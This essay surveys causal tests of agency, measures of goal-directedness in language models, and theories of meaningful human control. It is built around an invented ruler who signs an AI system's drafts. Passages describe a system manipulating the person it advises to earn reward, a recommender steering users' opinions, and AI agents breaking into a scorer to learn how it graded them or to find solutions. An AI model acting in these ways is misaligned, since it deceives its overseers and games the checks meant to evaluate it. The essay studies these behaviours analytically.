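| 0.50 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

A mouse that wants cheese goes left in the second and third rows and right in the fourth, while the mouse with the habit goes right every time. The last row doesn't help tell the two mice apart, because neither direction is better.

The mouse also needs a chance to find out what has changed. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for only one trial, even a clever mouse will go right. The experimenter has to leave the cheese in its new place over many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles.

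The same method can distinguish ends from means. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese. Suppose the experimenter gives out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. She can also carry the mouse to a random square, whatever it tries to do. If it still changes direction when she moves the cheese, it isn't doing so to get the cheese. Perhaps the smell pulls it to one side.

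### The procedure and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues turned this into a general procedure for finding the agents in a system:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one and record whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, including the rules that govern how each variable depends on the others.
2. When one party's behaviour responds to a change in something, cut that thing off from its further effects. If the response remains, the thing may be an objective in its own right.
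3. Cut the party's behaviour off from its own effects. If it still responds, discard the response, because it doesn't depend on results.
4. Label the remaining responses as decisions and the things they respond to as objectives. Treat decisions and objectives that are linked together as belonging to one agent.

The mouse's choice, its position and its meal each have a rule. The rules count as variables too, so there are six variables and 30 ordered pairs to test. A model of a government with 20 variables and their rules would have 1,560 pairs. Faster methods exist, but nobody could run most of these experiments on a working government.

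Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents and objectives if certain assumptions hold. Every agent must choose what best serves its objective after every change, and it must not switch between equally good options for no reason. Nothing except decisions may respond to changes the way decisions do. The experimenter must be able to set each link to any pattern, and the agents must understand what she has done.

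The assumption most likely to fail is about how agents are connected. When a person and a robot share exactly the same objective, the procedure merges them into a single agent, so it couldn't distinguish the signing ruler from a system with the same objective as hers. It can also miss an agent whose choice serves its objective only by changing how someone else behaves. For example, if a ruler rejects a draft on a matter she doesn't care about, only to keep the firm careful, the procedure might not identify her as an agent in that decision.

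### When the ruler and the system both adapt

Suppose each of the ruler's 100 drafts proposes either speed cameras or a lower speed limit for one road. Voters like cameras, and she wants their votes. The firm gives the system a point for every draft she signs unaltered, and adjusts the system each month to raise its score. In an ordinary year, 85 drafts propose cameras. She changes 5 of the other 15 to cameras, so 90 roads get them.

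In one experiment, voters turn against cameras, which changes how she benefits from the outcomes, and both she and the firm learn of the change. Another experiment keeps voters' views the same but changes how the system benefits, by giving it two points for each lower limit she signs. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Drafts proposing cameras | Drafts she changes | Roads that get cameras |
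|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 85 | 5, to cameras | 90 |
| Voters turn against cameras | 24 | 8, to lower limits | 16 |
| A signed lower limit earns two points | 55 | 15, to cameras | 70 |

The ruler and the system both adapt when the voters change their minds. The ruler used to strike out lower limits and now strikes out cameras, and the system now proposes far fewer cameras. When the points change, only the system adapts. The ruler changes 15 drafts instead of 5, but her rule is the same, since she still catches one unwelcome draft in three. If she had begun to catch two in three, she would have adapted too.

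The experiment also shows why the system follows the voters. If the drafts stopped following public opinion once the firm awarded the same points whether or not she signed, her approval had been a means to the score, as the mouse's position was a means to the cheese.

Neither party calculates perfectly. A system that cared only about points would propose a lower limit on every road in the last row, since she signs two thirds of them and an average of 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 points is better than 1. This system moves only part of the way toward that, which violates the assumption that agents always choose what serves them best. The experimenter therefore has to decide how large a response must be to count, because the theorem sets no threshold.

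A ruler could also adapt only to the advice she receives. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common machine learning design in which a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* takes the action the critic rates highest. If the world changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor follows them. If the experimenter changes the world but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor behaves as before. The same test would work on the ruler. If she kept approving cameras after voters turned against them, while the system's briefings stayed the same, she would be responding to the briefings and not to the voters.

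The actor and critic together pursue reward, which examining the critic alone would miss. The critic's only objective is accurate prediction, so a model that treats the actor as a mere mechanism suggests that nothing in the design is trying to change the world. Similarly, an adviser who wants only to be right and a ruler who wants only to follow good advice can together push policy hard in one direction.

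### Is the system trying to change her mind?

A system's drafts can shift the ruler's wishes as a side effect, or the system can write them for that purpose. In the second case, the system would change its drafts if the ruler responded to them differently. One proposal for making online recommendations safer was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this safeguard may fail if a company builds the model from the records of past users, because those records include how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people began to react differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

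In the ruler's case, the experimenter would change what persuades her without changing anything about the roads. Suppose statistics usually move her, and she announces that she will now give more weight to letters from the public. If the next drafts are full of letters but still propose the same policies, the system is adapting to what persuades her. This may be harmless, since a good teacher also explains things differently to different pupils. It would be more worrying if the letters it chose all favoured the option that earned it more points.

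### Where the agent begins and ends

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. By the causal definition, the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the new heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that made it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the developer freezes the system, it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training with that change would have produced a different system.

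The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. A model that includes all three variables labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the objective. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the readings, the designer appears to be aiming only at a certain kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, but they differ on what the decision or the objective is.

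So if a study of the ruler left out the firm, it could make the system look like the source of choices the firm had made. In the camera example, the firm adjusts the system every month, and perhaps only those adjustments changed the drafts. To check, the experimenter could stop the adjustments, give the system the news about the voters, and see whether its drafts changed.

A language model may well pass this test. Its developer fixes its internal settings before release, but the model can still read that voters now dislike cameras and immediately write a different draft. People also learn of most changes by being told. So the conclusion that a frozen system is not an agent applies only to systems that can't pick up changes while in use. The timing of the response helps show whose agency is at work. The system itself is adapting if its drafts change as soon as it reads the news, but if they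 change only after the firm retrains it, the agent is the firm together with its training process. Both can happen at once, with the system adapting to voters within a day while the firm adapts the system to its own interests over a year.

### Agents as the better explanation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, based on how we predict behaviour. When we use the laws of physics to predict how a stone will fall, we take what he called the *physical stance*. When we predict a chess player's moves by assuming that she wants to win and knows the rules, we take the *intentional stance*. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) states the test as whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than physics does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the view as roughly that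 there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, by listing how it reacts to each input, or as an agent, by naming a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Each description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If both start out equally likely, then

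P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
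| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the balloon counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. A thermostat is a borderline case because the descriptions "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple.

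This method needs no intervention, so it suits historical records. But Kenton and colleagues object that it considers only what a system actually does, and may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock's behaviour happens to be ideal. It also has little evidence to use when there are few possible actions. "It goes right" is as short a description of the mouse as "it wants the cheese", and only moving the cheese can distinguish the two. Orseau and colleagues also note that if computing time is ignored, a fixed amount of extra program can redescribe any agent as a device, so the device description is never longer than the agent description by more than that amount. Armstrong and Mindermann met a similar obstacle when they tried to infer preferences from behaviour.

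Some researchers accept that we can choose how to describe a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is ideal for some task. The causal test is stricter, since the mouse with the habit fails it whatever the observer thinks. But its labels still depend partly on the observer, who chooses the variables.

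### What an action was for

Knowing that a party is an agent doesn't reveal which results it intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends a result of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that other action was certain to bring about the same result. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

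People often act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of results that, if guaranteed together, would remove the reason to act. They also propose a version that an observer can test without knowing anyone's beliefs, by fixing the results and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The two versions agree if the system always chooses what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

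The test could be used on the speed cameras, which both save lives and raise money from fines. Suppose the treasury promises the firm the same amount from the fines whatever the ruler signs, and the number of drafts proposing cameras then falls from 85 to 40. That would mean the fines were part of the reason for the drafts. If the ruler's own corrections don't change, the fines weren't part of her reason for making them.

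A causal experiment could also check what METR inferred about the break-in at Hugging Face, where most attacking agents wrote that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI could repeat the test in a sealed copy and tell the agents everything about the scorer. If the attacks stopped, the written reasons would look sincere. If they continued, that motive alone would not explain them, and the experimenter would have to supply the solutions as well, since most of the agents had been looking for those too.

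Telling a system that a result is guaranteed can affect it in other ways too, as one of the demonstrations by Ward and colleagues shows. GPT-4, a 2023 model, translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, the model refused. The added sentence named the explosive, so it may have revealed what the text was, or it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more plausible than the one a literal reading of the test implies, that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Similarly, agents given a full account of the scorer might conclude that someone was watching them.

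### Recent experiments on language models

A system that doesn't adapt may be unable to, or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with its own abilities. Let R be its actual result, R₀ the result of acting at random and R* the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Then

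goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. The researchers estimate R* from how well the model measures blocks when that is its only task. If random choice would give 15 cm, full use of its ability (R*) would give 17 cm, and its actual tower is 16 cm, the model scores 0.5. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

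Training can also leave habits that look like goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. But an object that resembled a goal and earned nothing still influenced its path, perhaps because keys mean progress in many games. A model that has seen only one goal in each situation can learn to link the situation with an action and ignore the goal. To counter this, *EVOKE* (2026) keeps the situation and the available actions the same, replaces the goal, and trains the model to choose again.

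Looking inside a system does not replace such experiments, because an internal cause is not enough to show agency. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti et al., 2019) traced the causes of actions step by step through simulated creatures with at most eight "neurons", which had evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Internal states caused a larger share of the actions in creatures with one sensor than in those with two, which fits the one-sensor creatures' greater need for memory. But an alarm clock also rings because of its internal state, and it rings whether or not anyone is in bed.

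Larger networks are harder to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a signal inside a language model that predicted quite well how firmly the model had settled on its next action (a rank correlation of 0.77). When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push it towards a particular action, the model took that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction. They altered only certain parts of the model, so another intervention might work. Still, someone who finds "raise the fuel tax" inside the ruler's system would need to change it and see whether the drafts change before concluding that it caused them.

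### Agency without control

An agent may have very little control. On very slippery ice, where p = 0.5, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it does. It is still an agent, since it would adapt if the ice melted.

Adapting can even put an agent under someone else's control. A laboratory assistant can send the mouse left or right by moving the cheese, but only because the mouse responds to results. The mouse with the habit would not change direction. Kenton and colleagues remark that people, too, may be almost perfect agents in some settings and "manipulable like tools in others". If the system controls what the ruler believes about voters, it can steer her because she responds to them.

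To find out who controls an outcome, then, we need to know how far the outcome moves, and not only who responds. In the camera example, 74 roads changed when the voters turned, but only 20 changed when the firm doubled the points. That suggests that the roads follow the ruler's objective more than the system's, although the comparison depends on the size of each change. If the firm had offered ten points and the system had proposed a lower limit everywhere, she would have changed 33 drafts, and 67 roads would have had the option she didn't want. (Dividing the credit for a single decision between them is a separate problem.)

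An outcome can also be settled when no agent is at work. Suppose the firm freezes a simple system that always proposes cameras, and then goes out of business. The ruler signs every draft unread. Voters turn against cameras, but she doesn't notice and nobody is left to retrain the system, so every road still gets cameras. The drafts settle the outcome, but no one would act differently if cameras began to cause accidents, so on Chin and colleagues' definition nobody controls the outcome.

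## What does meaningful human control require?

When nobody controls an outcome, it can also be unclear who should answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create such cases, because their makers and users can't predict what they will do. He called this a *responsibility gap*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts that Sparrow considered holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for a robot's war crime, and rejected all three options. Sparrow thought a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such robots.

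"Meaningful human control" was a less drastic answer. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks. The word "meaningful" rules out a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. But the diplomats had no theory of what more she would need to be in control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

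### Guidance control

They started from a theory of free will in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control a person needs to be responsible for an action. Their answer was *guidance control*, which a person has when she acts from a way of deciding that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

A person's way of deciding is moderately responsive if it lets her recognise the reasons that bear on a choice in many circumstances and leads her to act on them in at least some. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to go out to help a person in the street, but be unable to do so because of his fear. A way of deciding is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame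 her for them. Brainwashing fails this condition. Tossing a coin over an important matter can pass it, because she knowingly chose that method and can't blame the coin afterwards.

A person can have guidance control over an outcome even if she couldn't have brought about a different one. Suppose a learner in a car with dual controls turns right for her own reasons. The instructor wanted her to turn right and would have taken over if she had tried to go left. She couldn't have made the car go left, but she guided it to the right and is responsible for the turn.

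In this example the instructor has effective control, since only the instructor could have made the car go either way. So a theory built on guidance control identifies the people who may have to answer for an outcome, but they may not be the people who determine it.

### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza considered how one person's mind reaches a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the person, the machines they act through, and the surrounding rules and institutions as one system. Their *tracking* condition requires this system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts.

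"Respond" means more than getting the right result. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and made no mistakes on new pictures. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was looking for snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Like the causal test of agency, tracking therefore depends on what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different.

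Cars that either a person or software can drive show why it matters which reasons the system responds to. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a white lorry that its software had mistaken for sky, and the driver died. In one respect the car tracked his reasons very well, because he had chosen to let it steer and it would have braked if he had. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car didn't respond to that wish when it failed to see the lorry, or earlier, when it kept driving although he wasn't ready to take over.

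Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, whose work Veluwenkamp summarises, order such reasons from *proximal* to *distal*. A driver may steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she is going home, or because she wants an early night to do her job well. The intention to steer is the most proximal reason, being simple and close in time to the action. The others are increasingly distal, and society's traffic rules are more distal still. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a rule that a car could follow, under which no proximal reason overrides a more distal one. If a driver was about to steer into another car, the software would take over, because her wish to get home safely and the law both rank above her intention to turn the wheel.

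Software that takes over from a driver can therefore increase human control in this sense, if it serves her deeper reasons better than her own driving does.

### Tracing

Responding to reasons isn't enough if no person stands behind the system. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy it who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
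- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A person doesn't have to meet these conditions at the moment of harm to be responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he decided earlier to drink, knowing that he would drive.

The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. No one meets both conditions, so there is still a gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore argue that following the official targeting procedure is not enough for a commander to keep control. Before launching an autonomous drone,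 she would have to judge, among other things, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

Robotic surgery is an easy case. Most surgical robots copy the movements of the surgeon's hands, and she can override the robot at any moment (Calvert, 2025, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*). One person directs the robot, knows what it does and is responsible for it.

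The Dutch tax authority's system for finding fraud in childcare benefits was much further from this. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. A system that scores two applications differently only because of nationality is responding to something that is no reason to suspect fraud. The reviewing officials also fail the tracing condition, since they didn't know what the scores were based on. But the people who chose nationality as an indicator presumably did know, and the system responded to their reasons, however bad.

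### Four properties, and attempts to measure them

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can aim for:

1. The designers state the situations in which the system may operate, including its moral limits, and the system stays within them.
2. The people and the AI system have suitable and compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
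3. The people have enough ability and authority over the system to act on their responsibility.
4. Each of the AI system's actions is linked to the action of a person who is aware of her moral responsibility.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire based on the last three. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road while software helped to steer. In every automated trial, the software steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. Afterwards, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how far they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car. The more the drivers and the software had pushed the wheel against each other, the less the drivers tended to feel that the car understood their intentions. Drivers disliked software that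 resisted them and welcomed gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go.

George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, since all the drivers were between 23 and 36 and had ties to one university. The ratings also measure how much control drivers feel they have, and a driver can feel fully in control of a car that is heading for a motorcyclist she hasn't seen.

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested tracking more directly by changing the reasons they gave an AI model and observing its decisions. They gave the model, which reads pictures and text, a scene of a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind, first with no human reasons in its instructions and then with reasons such as safety and efficiency. The researchers also varied the gap to oncoming traffic,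 whether there was a car behind, and how long the car had been waiting.

Stating the reasons in the instructions moved the model's decisions significantly towards what experts recommended, though the model responded to some circumstances more than to others. This is better evidence than the model's own explanations, which it could make up to fit a decision it had already reached. The experiment shows that the model can follow reasons it is given, but not whether it would notice them unprompted.

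Tracing can also be scored. Calvert describes a model that estimates how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car, from the driver outwards, can exert over it.

### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track, as long as the reasons are human. A car that obeys the speed limit when its passenger is in a hurry can therefore be under meaningful human control, by legislators rather than the passenger. This is sensible for traffic, but it doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track when the designer, the user and the public all have some claim.

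Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, handle such conflicts by scoring each path a car could take against the reasons of several people, giving each person a weight, and adding a function that discourages paths that leave anyone out. In an invented example, staying behind a cyclist scores 1 for the law, 1 for the cyclist and 0.1 for the impatient passenger, while overtaking scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, staying behind wins by an average of 0.70 to 0.63. A rule that picks the path with the highest minimum score would choose overtaking, because its lowest score is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. Both rules respond to all three sets of reasons, but whoever chooses the rule decides whether the car overtakes.

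Veluwenkamp thinks the debate has also mixed up two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If a woman takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Someone under hypnosis or in the grip of an addiction still acts from beliefs and desires, but lacks control because she can't respond to good reasons. So if meaningful human control rests on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, systems should track good reasons and not whatever people happen to want.

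This is a problem for anyone who expects tracking to show who is responsible. Utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If the operator has a reason to prevent a crash, so does the designer. No set of reasons then belongs to the operator alone, so a car's response to those reasons can't show that she is the one responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three options. Defenders can reject agent-neutral reasons, go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theories of responsibility, or, as he prefers, let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

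Kozlovski objects that systems sometimes ought to respect bad reasons. A gambler may tell his car to take him to a casino, where he will spend his child's college fund. That is a terrible decision, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Kozlovski also points out that good reasons often don't settle a choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, and that they aren't exactly equal either. Some philosophers would settle such a choice by making the standard of comparison more precise. Ruth Chang thinks the person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it.

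Such choices matter a great deal to who is in control. If the signing ruler's reasons favour two road-safety policies about equally, a system that tracks those reasons perfectly may draft either one. It then makes a choice that Chang thinks a person should make for herself.

### A gap in responsibility or in control?

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or the blame falls indirectly on people such as its designers, manufacturer or regulators. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, where a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

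Suppose the acceptable risk for a delivery robot is one serious injury in a million trips, and the robot averages five. It has a control gap even in a year when it hurts nobody. The gap does not narrow if the manufacturer accepts liability for everything. A robot that meets the standard may still injure someone, and that may be an accident for which nobody is to blame.

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. The paper lists four ways to close one: make the machine a moral agent, engineer it to be safe, restrain it socially, or provide meaningful human control. Some of these remedies could work without leaving any person in charge. A machine that was a perfect moral agent would close the gap by itself, so closing control gaps is a different aim from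 keeping humans in control.

Responsibility, however, covers more than blame. Kozlovski discusses the case of Herbert, an executive who rejects a job applicant, April, because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He isn't to blame, and the decision doesn't show that he is racist, but he can't explain it to April. Even if the system's designers deserve the blame, nobody she deals with can tell her why she was rejected. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* accordingly argues that it is a mistake to dismiss the whole problem or to hope that a new law or technical tool will solve it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, one about knowledge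 and one about control.

### Is the idea too vague?

Governments have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for more than ten years without agreeing on what it requires. Liu and Xu, citing the philosopher Scott Robbins, note that no definition is generally accepted. Jovana Davidovic, another philosopher, argued in 2023 that people want meaningful human control for different purposes, including safety, accountability and respect for human dignity. These purposes can call for different arrangements. For example, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor may be safer without her, but her presence may still matter for dignity.

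The vagueness is partly deliberate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons, the relevant people and the sufficient degree of responsiveness all depend on the setting. People can then write precise rules for each setting. Calvert describes a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini for weapons rules with an "if" part, which states the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and a "then" part, which states what a person must do. Such a rule might allow a ship's system to fire at incoming missiles over open sea under supervision, but require a person to approve each target near a town. The rule is clear enough to follow, but whoever writes it decides what counts as meaningful, and a government that wants fewer restrictions can write a looser rule and still call it "meaningful human control".

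### Does it show who rules?

Meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems, and it can mislead as a test of who decides outcomes. Suppose a system assigns hospital beds by need, urgency and fairness better than any official does. It adjusts when the medical facts change but ignores officials who ask for a different rule. If tracking means responding to good reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, this system passes the tracking test even though nobody can direct it.

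Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for a person behind the bed system, since they hold that even a highly responsive system isn't under human control if nobody understands and endorses what it does. But its designer might understand it completely and accept all the blame, and still have built it so that even she can't change it. The system would then meet both conditions as they are worded, although she set the rule once and the officials who came after her decide nothing. Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and willing to act to prevent unwanted outcomes. That would exclude the bed system, but only by adding the power to reverse a decision, which the wording of the condition leaves out.

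The opposite case is a system that serves a dictator perfectly. It changes course whenever he changes his mind, he knows exactly what it can do, and he boasts that everything it does is his work. The system meets both conditions for him, even though his subjects' wishes have no effect on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon can't obey the laws of war and uses it anyway. She is culpable because she is in control. The test also gives the right answer about the dictator, as long as readers don't take "human control" to mean control by humans in general.

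### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what happens when people have responsibility without the control that should go with it. The nearest human operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame and protecting the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the company's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

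She was partly to blame, since she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But her job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people do badly over long periods, and she had no say over the braking. Kozlovski makes the general point that naming a safety driver as the responsible person doesn't satisfy tracing. The driver also needs the training to do the job and a system that makes it possible.

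A crumple zone can look like successful tracing, since in both cases the record leads to a named person. To tell them apart, we have to ask what that person knew and could have done. A motorway driver who needs eight seconds to take over but gets two seconds' notice is in a crumple zone, because they could not have responded in time.

### Both conditions applied to the ruler

An observer could test tracking in the case of the signing ruler by taking 40 of the system's drafts, changing one thing at a time and having the system write each draft again. The figures in the table are invented. The last column subtracts the 2 drafts in 40 that change for no good reason, as Dahl subtracted the probability that the inspectors would have acted anyway.

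| What the observer changes | Drafts that change to match (of 40) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's stated priorities | 30 | 0.70 |
| The firm's instructions to the system | 38 | 0.90 |
| Evidence of harm to people who didn't vote for her | 10 | 0.20 |
| Something irrelevant, such as the order of the files | 2 | 0 |

The system tracks the ruler fairly well and the firm better. If tracking means responding to good reasons, the third row matters most, and the system does badly on it. If tracking means responding to some human's reasons, the system passes easily, and the firm has the best claim to be that human. The theory gives no threshold for judging whether 0.70 is enough.

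Her case does worse on tracing. She accepts that voters will hold her responsible, but she doesn't know where the system tends to go wrong. The firm's engineers know, but they think whoever signs a decision is responsible for it, and their contract probably says so. Like the commanders and the programmers, each side has half of what tracing requires. If a draft does serious harm, she will be blamed, though whether she is in a crumple zone depends on how much she could have found out.

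She could fix this by having the engineers brief her on the system's weak points until she understands them. The system would then meet the tracing condition through her, but the briefings alone would leave its responsiveness to her at 0.70. She would have a better claim to be responsible for the drafts, but wouldn't necessarily decide any more of them.

Her responsibility may also come from an earlier decision. Suppose she lets most of her staff go in March, and in December she signs a harmful draft because nobody left in her office can check it. If she could have foreseen this in March, she may, like the drunk driver, be fully responsible for the harm, even though she no longer had the means to prevent it in December.

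## Can people and AI systems hold control together, as a group?

The signing ruler accepts responsibility for her decisions but doesn't know where the system tends to go wrong. The firm's engineers know, but they don't accept responsibility. The ruler, the engineers and the system might control the decisions as a team, but only if a group can be in control of something and an AI system can be a member of that group.

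People often produce an outcome side by side without acting as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example by the philosopher John Searle. Rain starts to fall, and people scattered around a park run to the shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people are dancers, and they make the same movements as part of a performance in the park. An observer might see no difference, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle thinks the two cases differ in what the people intend.

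### Shared plans and joint commitments

The American philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together in terms of each person's own plans. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. They do so if

1. each intends that they travel there together,
2. each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, and not by throwing the other into the boot of a car,
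3. each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they adjust to each other on the way,
4. each will normally keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, and
5. each can find out that the other conditions hold.

Bratman claims only that these conditions are enough, so other arrangements might do the same work.

The fourth condition explains how two people can control one outcome. Bratman argues that Ana can intend that she and Ben go to Boston, even though she controls only herself, because if Ben's intention depends on hers, she can be fairly confident that they will go if she keeps her intention. Suppose they reach Boston 95 times in 100 when she keeps it and never when she drops it. Dahl's subtraction, applied to the trip instead of to a person, gives her a power of 0.95 − 0 = 0.95. Ben's may be 0.95 too. One person's control over the trip therefore need not reduce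 the other's, although dividing the credit for it is a harder problem.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks a shared intention also binds people to one another. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) defines a shared intention as a joint commitment to intend something "as a body". If two people are walking to the bank together and one stops halfway, the other is entitled to demand an explanation. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) also argues that nobody may leave early without the others' agreement. Some philosophers find this too strict. Bratman objects that the members of a string quartet could play together while all insisting that they owed one another nothing.

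### Groups that are agents

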